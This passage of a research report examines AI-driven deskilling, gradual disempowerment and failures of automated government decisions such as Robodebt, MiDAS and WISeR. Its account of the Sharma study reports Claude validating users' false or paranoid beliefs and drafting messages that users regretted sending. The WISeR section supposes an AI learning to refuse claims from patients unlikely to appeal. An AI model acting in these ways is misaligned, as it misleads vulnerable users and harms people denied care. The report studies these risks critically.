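Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either Norwegian group, but this does not rule out a loss of skill. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' true rate after the software was removed could be between about 23 and 31 per cent, and a fall to 23 per cent would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors' improvement almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. These doctors had also gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which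 could have hidden some deskilling. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by their final test, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary and fade once people stop using AI. If so, a benefits agency might restore its caseworkers' skill by switching its AI off for a while, though it would have to try this to find out. That is more hopeful than the formal models' predictions.

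The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) comes closer to the Polish situation, because its doctors also worked both with and without AI during the same period. One centre put the software in half of its examination rooms and tracked detection for three years, using 4,712 examinations of matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may also have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

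The Norwegian and Japanese results make it less likely that AI causes a large and lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while doctors keep using the software, is still quite possible.

### People who learn with an assistant

Experienced colonoscopists can lose a skill they already have, but Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse is more about people who never gain the knowledge because they never do the work that teaches it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), an experiment for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Shen and Tamkin tested whether this happens to programmers.

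In one experiment, 52 programmers completed tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and those who had worked alone averaged 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

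The programmers who let the assistant write their code learned least, while those who asked it conceptual questions did much better. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the programmers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked questions may have been keener to understand. The quiz also came straight after a single short session, so it doesn't measure how much they would know after a year of working with the library and having to fix their own mistakes.

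*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants solved puzzles without AI, then in a phase when they might be able to request its help, and then without AI again. Their improvement was related less to how often they asked for help than to whether they kept reasoning for themselves. This too is a correlation over a short period. If it holds more generally, an agency that wanted to protect its trainees' skills would need to know whether they had tried to decide a claim before opening the AI assistant, since counting how often they opened it would reveal little.

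In a much larger study, signs of AI use went with worse results for some people and better results for others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise for competitions, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the teams in two elite competitions, but not among users with such a link. Among newer users who reached the International Collegiate Programming Contest, those whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI.

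The study's explanation is that people who let AI do their practice for them fail to qualify, so the contest admits mainly those who use AI to practise better. These are correlations, and talented people may be better at learning from any tool. A programmer who has learned the skill and one who has not can produce the same work with AI, so only a test without AI will distinguish them. An agency could cheaply give its trainee caseworkers such a test.

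### What people hand over in ordinary conversations

Participants in an experiment do a task that someone else has chosen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to see what people delegate by choice. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

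They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into the view that economic needs should come first, or, at her request, write a public comment on the plan that misstates her position.

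By this definition, losing a skill is not always disempowering. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants using satellite navigation.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They looked for conversations in which the AI confirmed a user's doubtful beliefs, or in which the user let the AI make moral judgements or decisions that depended on the user's values. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

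Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these conversations Claude might, for example, confirm someone's belief that her colleagues and relatives were conspiring against her. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

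The researchers also looked for signs that users had already been harmed. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In 0.018 per cent, a user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, and regretted it at once because it did not sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice will not go back and tell it.

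These percentages are less precise than they look. The model's rating was within one level of the human rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. Because severe ratings are rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort their share. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would amount to 0.05 per cent of conversations, about two-thirds of the reported figure. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and should not be used for precise estimates.

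In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false were also rated above average, perhaps because the users had not noticed that it was false. Ratings were well below average only where users appeared to have made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values, and these users often expressed regret.

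Oberman assumes that people who rely on an AI system rate its answers more highly. Sharma and colleagues show that users can give higher ratings to conversations that may be bad for them, but researchers would have to follow the same people over many conversations to test whether a person's ratings rise as she becomes more reliant. Companies also don't always train directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, and using it to select answers neither increased nor reduced disempowering answers by much.

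Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but different people may also have started leaving ratings, or users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. The data are not enough to separate these causes.

Sharma and colleagues connect their results to gradual disempowerment through competition. People will probably have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. Suppose one charity's staff think carefully about every response to a government consultation, while another's let AI decide what to argue and submit ten times as many. If the second charity wins more influence and funding, others may copy it, and public debate will increasingly contain positions that nobody has thought through.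 Important work could then drift away from human values even though people were still nominally doing it.

The study does not test this argument, because it has no data on whether people who delegate their judgement outcompete those who don't. The highest rates of disempowerment potential were also in conversations about private life. Sharma and colleagues say that the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without much situational disempowerment, since people can see their situation clearly and still have no influence over it.

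### From people who lose skill to institutions that lose understanding

Nobody has yet shown that an institution stopped understanding its own decisions because AI had eroded its staff's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives one reason this is hard to study. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only in small groups. Usage records cover millions of conversations, but they don't show what people could do without AI.

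Better data on individuals would not be enough to measure an institution's understanding, because an institution can know more or less than its average employee. Suppose every caseworker in the benefits agency became a fifth worse at deciding claims alone, roughly the relative decline that Budzyń and colleagues found among colonoscopists. The agency might still understand its decisions well if it kept clear records and a small team that decided some claims by hand. Another agency might lose its understanding without any caseworker becoming less skilled, because its experienced caseworkers had retired and it had hired nobody to replace them. Researchers who tested the retired caseworkers would find that they could still do the job.

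Understanding an institution is also a different kind of skill from finding a polyp. A colonoscopist has a well-defined target, and a laboratory can check what she finds. An official who understands her agency knows why it has a rule, which claimants the rule treats badly and who could change it. She may have learned this from years of deciding difficult claims. If so, she would eventually lose this wider understanding too if she fell out of practice at deciding them. That seems likely, but none of these studies tested it.

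To test whether individuals' loss of skill weakens their institution, researchers could have an agency introduce a model in each of its offices at a different, randomly chosen time. Over several years, they could check whether each office's staff could still explain its refusals to a tribunal, find a fault planted in the rules, and process a week's claims with the model switched off. If offices that had used the model for longer did worse, and their caseworkers' individual loss of skill accounted for the difference, that would be direct evidence of the effect. At present the effect is only inferred, and the evidence that AI use makes individuals less skilled is itself mixed.

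## Investigations of automated decisions that went wrong

Judges, auditors and official inquiries are well placed to find out whether officials still know what their own institution is doing, because many of them can compel officials to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Experiments can't show this, though they can show whether doctors or programmers lose a skill. The findings of official investigations make it possible to ask the same questions about each failed system: what the institution delegated, why people couldn't follow it, who inside understood it, how the error came to light, how long that took and who stopped it.

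### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to demand money from people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare. A claimant's payment each fortnight depended on her earnings in that fortnight, but the government used annual tax figures. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided her annual income by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result did not match what she had reported.

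Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The average makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. Anyone can follow this calculation and see that it fails for people whose income varies, as it does for many people who need benefits for only part of a year.

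Officials had used averages before, but had usually also asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, claimants had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It found that in 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out this advice. In 2018 an outside law firm also concluded that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked it to finalise its draft advice. The commission described "dishonesty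 and collusion to prevent the Scheme’s lack of legal foundation coming to light", in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

Some claimants contested their debts and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so later claimants could not know that others with the same problem had won. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme also continued despite several inquiries by oversight agencies. The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions and that the department alert senior officials to them.

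Legal aid lawyers took test cases to the Federal Court, where a ruling would have been much harder to ignore. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging and conceded that one claimant's debt was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in 2021, put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. Other counts are higher, and Information Age says 526,000 people received notices.

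### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid working parents a childcare allowance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. It wrongly made tens of thousands of parents repay large sums, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A harsh reading of the law ruined these parents, though people often describe the affair as a scandal about an algorithm. A risk model did discriminate against some of them.

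The model scored applications for the risk that they were wrong, and staff checked those with high scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as a risk indicator, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the human rights organisation Amnesty International described the model as self-learning and reported that the staff received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

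The consequences of a check depended on the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they could not document all of their contribution, the tax authority demanded back the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €400 short on the contribution had to repay all €10,000. For years the tax authority maintained that the law required this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed until October 2019.

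Human officials, rather than the model, selected some of the parents who suffered. A fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of families because they had used the same childcare agency. In one case that began in 2014, more than 200 families lost their allowance. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of them in 2017. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, advised that it had acted unlawfully and should compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

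Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. It took a persistent lawyer, two journalists and several members of parliament to make the facts public. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax authority, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding it so long.

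Without the model, officials might have checked fewer foreign nationals, but the parents they did check would still have faced ruin over a missing receipt. Under a milder law, the model would still have discriminated, but most of its victims would have lost some time and perhaps a few hundred euros. The model's opacity matters most for the discrimination, because staff might have objected if they could have seen that nationality had raised an applicant's score.

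### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays for home care for disabled people who might otherwise have to live in nursing homes. Until 2016, nurses assessed them and used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help each person needed with washing, dressing and eating. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services introduced an algorithm. According to the department's *Court ordered information*, the federal government had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Nurses still filled in a long questionnaire, but software now used some of the answers to put each person in a category with a set number of hours.

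Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, and Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, both had their hours cut. They sued in federal court, and in 2016 Judge D. P. Marshall ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of how it was changing the calculation. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers brought the case, the ruling protected more than 7,000 people (*Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts*, 2016).

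A new notice would not have shown whether the algorithm was sound, so in January 2017 seven recipients sued again, this time in state court. They argued that the department had made a new rule in secret, although the law required it to announce the rule and invite comments. Their hours had allegedly fallen by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, which summarises the state Supreme Court's decision to uphold a temporary ban.

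The litigation also exposed ordinary programming errors. Colin Lecher (2018) reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* that the vendor had installed a version that did not account for diabetes, and that errors in coding cerebral palsy had affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. The vendor had thought its version was correct. Someone with the questionnaire and the formula could have found these errors in an afternoon.

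In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. Within days, the department tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule. Griffen again ordered the department to stop using it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018), then suspended the emergency rule and found the department in contempt of court (Associated Press, 2018).

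The courts had stopped the algorithm about two years and four months after its introduction because of how the department had adopted it. Neither case was decided on how much help a person with cerebral palsy needs. The department later adopted a new rule by the proper procedure, and the judge lifted the ban. The department still pursued its appeal, but the Supreme Court dismissed it because nothing remained to decide, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). Procedural law gave people a chance to comment, but it could not ensure that the replacement would give them enough care.

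### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Within about half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered most of the loss. The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated jointly.

At 2.32 p.m. an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the program's target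 for the next would be 900. If the high-speed firms then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 40,000, the target would rise to 3,600.

At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in these contracts for five seconds. The price stopped falling, then began to rise. No one had to understand the crash to end it, because the exchange had decided in advance that trading should pause if prices were about to move too far.

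Meanwhile, many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so strangely. Some of the remaining orders went through at prices as low as one cent or as high as $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Regulators needed almost five months to reconstruct about half an hour of trading during the crash of 6 May 2010. Twelve days after the crash, they published the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They had examined data on over 19 billion shares and on quotes for more than 7,800 securities for each millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010). The full account followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. One of the regulators' lessons, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues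 report on May 6 2010* (2010), was that when automated selling programs and algorithmic trading strategies interact, they can quickly drain a market of willing buyers.

The regulators' report was incomplete, as it did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with manipulating the same futures market by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and the CFTC alleged that he had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

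The selling program was simple. Events were hard to reconstruct because many firms' programs interacted, each firm kept its program secret from the others, and the records were scattered across many exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single database of all orders, which makes reconstruction easier but does not make the trading programs easier to read.

### Michigan and South Africa

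In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS, and for almost two years used it to accuse claimants of fraud with no human involvement. The accused faced penalties of up to four times the disputed sum. According to a lawsuit, MiDAS spread people's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks; Australia soon made essentially the same mistake. The agency ended the fully automated accusations in 2015, months after claimants sued in federal court.

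The agency then re-examined its old cases and reported in 2017 that 85 per cent of roughly 40,000 fully automated fraud findings had been wrong, as had 44 per cent of some 22,600 findings in which staff had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure how much the staff helped. But the agency can't claim that human involvement was much of a safeguard when 44 per cent of the findings involving staff were wrong.

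South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults whose income is no more than R624. The social security agency compares each application with government databases and the applicant's bank account. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found both checks unlawful in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala noted that both sides accepted that the databases were out of date, and that the "fully automated" bank check counted every deposit as income. A woman whose cousin put R700 into her account to pay for a funeral would lose that month's grant. She could appeal, but the rules barred her from submitting any evidence she had not included in her application.

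The judgment describes database searches and a test of whether deposits exceed R624, although the headline of The Conversation's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) uses the term AI. The checks appeared in published regulations, so they were not secret. According to the judgment, the agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala concluded that the government kept using it partly to reduce the number of people it had to pay.

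The government denies this and has appealed. It told the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026 that the checks prevent fraud and that the changes the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, as allAfrica's *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* reports. The judges reserved their decision, and the social development department has since told Parliament that it is still waiting for the ruling, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Monthly bank checks were still in use when the appeal was heard, more than a year and a half after the High Court had found them unlawful.

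### The cases compared

| Case | What was delegated | Source of opacity | Who inside understood | How the error came to light | How long it took | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Calculating and raising debts | Secrecy about legal advice | Government lawyers knew the legal flaw | Claimants' appeals, press, test cases | About 4½ years | Government, facing defeat in court |
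| Dutch childcare benefits | Choosing which applications to check | Secrecy, and a learned model that gave staff no reasons | An internal lawyer knew that families had been treated unlawfully | Parents' lawyer, Ombudsman, journalists, MPs | About 5 years from the 2014 group case | Council of State, and government under pressure from parliament |
| Arkansas home care | Setting hours of care | Secrecy and lack of expertise | Neither department nor vendor had noticed the coding errors | Recipients' lawsuits | 2 years 4 months | A state judge |
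| Flash crash | Selling and buying contracts and shares | Complex interaction and secrecy between firms | Each firm knew its own program, and nobody knew the whole | Prices showed it at once | Minutes to stop, nearly 5 months to explain | An automatic pause at the exchange |
| MiDAS | Finding fraud and imposing penalties | Claimants could not see the basis of the accusation | Unclear | Lawsuits, then a review of old cases | Almost 2 years | The agency, after claimants sued |
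| South African grant | Checking applicants' income | Very little | The agency had itself criticised the bank check | Lawsuit by campaigners | Ruled unlawful after almost 3 years under the 2022 regulations, appeal pending | High Court, if the ruling stands |

### Harm without an unreadable model

Only the Dutch risk model resembled the opaque models that worry Danaher or Kulveit and colleagues, and even there the worst harm came from a rule that any parent could read. Robodebt's calculation required only one division. In Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa, people inside the institution knew about serious faults and said so in writing, but no one had both the power to stop the system and a reason to do so. Ministers expected savings, and the people harmed by the errors had little money and few allies.

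This weakens the premise that institutions drift because nobody can follow the reasons for their decisions. It also means that disclosure would have had a limited effect. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies tell the public in plain language when they automate decisions, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts see the rules and algorithms. Publishing the code would probably have helped in Arkansas, where outsiders could have spotted the missing diabetes rule before anyone lost care. It would have made less difference to Robodebt, because journalists and academics were already explaining the fault with averaging in early 2017, and the scheme ran for almost three more years.

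Automation still contributed to the harm. In a passage quoted by IDM, the royal commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor. Frontline staff complained about Robodebt, and the commission later recommended better ways for them to be heard. The scheme could continue without their agreement, which fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument about leverage. But human officials carried out the Dutch fraud team's group punishments, so an institution that depends on people's labour can also be cruel.

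### How far the corrections count against permanence

In five of the six cases someone halted the process or changed the rule, and in South Africa a court has ordered the government to do so. Some of the governments tried hard to keep their systems, but none proved impossible to reverse. The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* credits a combination of activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with remedying Robodebt. If opaque delegation usually made institutions impossible to correct, at least some of these efforts would probably have failed completely.

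But the people harmed did not get back everything they lost. The mothers of people who died by suicide after receiving debt notices testified to the Robodebt commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. Some Dutch parents lost their homes, and compensation took years. An institution can recover from a mistake even when the people it harmed cannot, so these cases are much stronger evidence against the claim that delegation causes permanent loss of control than against the claim that it causes serious harm.

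Investigations also cannot show how often correction succeeds, because they cover only the failures that someone has discovered. If 50 agencies had faulty systems, outsiders discovered ten of them and the courts stopped nine, someone who read the judgments would see a success rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate would be 18 per cent. No one knows the real numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn them from inquiries alone. To estimate them, an auditor would have to pick systems at random, including ones nobody has complained about.

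The known cases were probably easier to discover than most. The same fault affected thousands of people, many of whom received a letter naming a sum of money or a number of hours, and lawyers could explain the fault to a judge in a sentence or two. A model that moves some claimants to a slower queue, or slightly reduces what each of them gets, would be much less likely to provoke a lawsuit. Simple rules may be overrepresented among the scandals partly because they are easier to expose. Most of the systems in the main cases also date from before 2020, when agencies used far fewer learned models than they do now, so the near absence of neural networks from these scandals is weak evidence that neural networks are safe.

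### If no one could reconstruct the rule

Some of the corrections would have worked just as well against a neural network. The Australian government had to show that a claimant owed it money, and a network's estimate of her fortnightly wages would have been no better evidence than an average. The Arkansas rulings concerned notice and public comment, which a department can fail to provide whatever software it uses. Michigan learned how many of its accusations were false by reviewing old claims, and it could have done the same with an opaque model.

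Finding everyone else with the same problem would be harder if a neural network had calculated the debts. Robodebt used one formula to average every claimant's income, so a lawyer who showed that it failed for one person with irregular earnings had shown that it failed for all such people. The government could then search its files for debts that relied on averaging and cancel them. A network might overestimate one woman's income because she had moved house often and another's because she worked in a seasonal trade, and a court could not use either case to identify which other debts were wrong. The government could cancel every debt, including the correct ones, or review them one at a time. At two hours each, 433,000 reviews would occupy about 500 people for a year.

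Testers who can't read a system's rule can still find some of its errors by changing the inputs. To find the Arkansas error, they could have run the same questionnaire through the software with and without diabetes and seen that the hours never changed. This also works on a neural network if the court or agency gives them access and someone thinks to test diabetes. But a network trained on past assessments is more likely to give diabetes too little weight for some people, such as those who also live alone, than to ignore it altogether. To recognise that error, the testers would need an experienced nurse to tell them the right number of hours.

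Discrimination would also be harder to prove with a neural network. The Dutch regulator was able to establish that nationality was one of the risk model's indicators. If the tax authority had used a neural network and left nationality out, the network might have picked up much the same information from addresses and family size. The regulator would then have had to compare the scores of Dutch and foreign applicants, using the kind of nationality data it had criticised the authority for keeping.

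Investigators would have less evidence for assigning responsibility if an opaque AI system made the decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains in its report that it relied heavily on emails and briefings because it lacked direct evidence of what had happened. Those documents existed because people had argued about whether to use averaging. If a model had learned in training to refuse people who rarely appeal, there might be no such emails. Investigators could still ask who chose the training target and who ignored the complaints, and those questions may be more important.

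The flash crash better shows what happens when several such systems interact. Investigators could ask trading firms why their programs had stopped buying, and the firms could often answer because people had written the rules that made the programs pause. A firm whose trading strategy came from a neural network could supply a record of its orders, timed to the millisecond, and still not know why the network had placed them. Regulators might then work out the sequence of events without learning which change would prevent another crash. They could still order trading to pause when prices moved too fast, since that safeguard doesn't require knowing the cause.

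When a benefits agency stops using an automated system, someone has to take over the claims. In Arkansas, nurses had set home care hours until 2016, so a judge was asking the state to do without a tool that was barely two years old. If the state had used the tool for twenty years, it might have had no one left who remembered how to set the hours without it.

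## How much governments and firms delegate now

Most of the systems that courts and inquiries have investigated were simple programs from before 2020. Governments and firms have since announced much more ambitious uses of AI, and some of these are now running. Finding out how much authority they have actually handed over requires comparing official promises with contracts, surveys, released records and agencies' registers of their systems. As of late 2026, these sources document a few programmes fairly well and almost everything else poorly.

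### Plans to let AI govern

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that AI agents would run half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the agents are meant for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will redesign its policies and procedures around what AI can do. The plan would involve the two highest degrees of delegation, in which AI makes decisions and helps design policy.

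So far this is mainly a plan. The Dubai Media Office reports that the cabinet has approved a first list of services for the public and businesses, and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. These announcements don't show how many decisions agents now make without an official, or what counts towards the 50 per cent. A ministry could count a visa service as converted when an agent fills in the form, or only when an agent can refuse the visa.

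The government will assess ministers on how well and how quickly they adopt AI. It also promises to keep assessing performance and impact, but the prime minister did not list accuracy or ease of appeal among the criteria for ministers. A minister who slowed down because the agents were making mistakes might get a worse assessment than one who hadn't checked for them.

Albania's AI "minister" shows that a government can announce much more delegation than it has put in place. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister for public procurement. Until then, the AI system had helped people obtain documents through a government website. Rama promised that it would gradually take over decisions about who wins public contracts, and that this would end corruption in tenders. But the presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and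 running Diella, and the government did not explain how people would oversee it. Helping people obtain documents involves much less delegation than choosing who wins a contract. Even if Diella did choose, someone would still have to write the criteria, and that person could write them to favour a particular company.

American officials have begun to use AI to write rules. In January 2026 Jesse Coburn of ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department hoped to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, only good enough. Six months earlier, The Washington Post had reported on an AI tool for deciding which federal regulations to abolish. The housing department had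 used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks.

In both cases officials still approve the result, so formally the AI only advises. But it advises on the design of policy, and a first draft settles many small questions that a hurried lawyer may not reopen. A draft might require airlines to report faults "promptly" where an experienced lawyer would have written "within 72 hours". An agency must normally publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, so an airline or a passengers' group can object to the wording without knowing which words came from Gemini.

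### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare is the US public health insurance scheme for people who are over 65 or disabled. In its traditional form, doctors seldom needed approval before treating someone. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to either ask a private contractor to approve certain procedures in advance, such as steroid injections in the spine, or let the contractor review the bill after treatment, before Medicare pays it. The contractors use AI to help check medical records against Medicare's rules. The programme is called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR).

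Medicare had reasons to look more closely at these procedures. Spending on one of them, skin substitutes for wounds, rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The programme is also small so far, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* predicted a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use the services it covers.

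The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) issued to the contractors, requires a contractor's clinician to review a request before the contractor refuses it. A person therefore formally decides on refusals, with advice from the AI. The guide does not attach the same explicit condition to approvals, which may leave room for software to grant them alone. In Ohio, the contractor, Innovaccer, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request until the software was ready.

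#### How the contractors earn money

CMS pays contractors for refusals. It starts from what Medicare typically spends on the procedure in that area, subtracts a share for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and pays the contractor 25 per cent of the rest, adjusted for quality. If a procedure typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the deduction is 10 per cent, the contractor earns $225 for a refusal and nothing for an approval. Poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS.

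CMS maintains that this does not reward contractors for refusing treatment. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes contractors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, because it will monitor refusals and can cut a poorly performing contractor's payments or remove it from the programme. But the agency's own actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

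The rules narrow this incentive a little, because a contractor loses its payment if it approves the same request when the doctor resubmits it within 120 days, or if someone wins an appeal. Doctors can resubmit any number of times, and each resubmission takes up the contractor's time without earning it another fee. The contractor therefore gains most from refusals that nobody challenges. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests at $225 each and doctors get 60 of those refusals reversed, it still keeps $9,000 for the other 40. Those 40 requests may be for patients whose doctors have the least time for paperwork. No one has shown that any contractor's AI has learned to pick out such patients, but the contractor would earn more if it did.

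A doctor whose request is refused receives a detailed explanation and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the field. A formal appeal is harder, because the doctor must first treat the patient anyway and submit a bill that Medicare will certainly reject. A clinic might take that risk for a cheap injection, but probably not for an expensive implant.

#### The first results

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the program's launch. In the first six months, visits for spinal steroid injections fell by 15 per cent relative to the other states, and visits for the other procedures fell by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that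 use of services that did not need approval hardly changed. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the decline.

Neprash says researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of having to ask permission, which would probably have deterred some doctors even if people had reviewed every request. To isolate the AI's effect, CMS would have to randomly assign some requests to clinicians who work without it.

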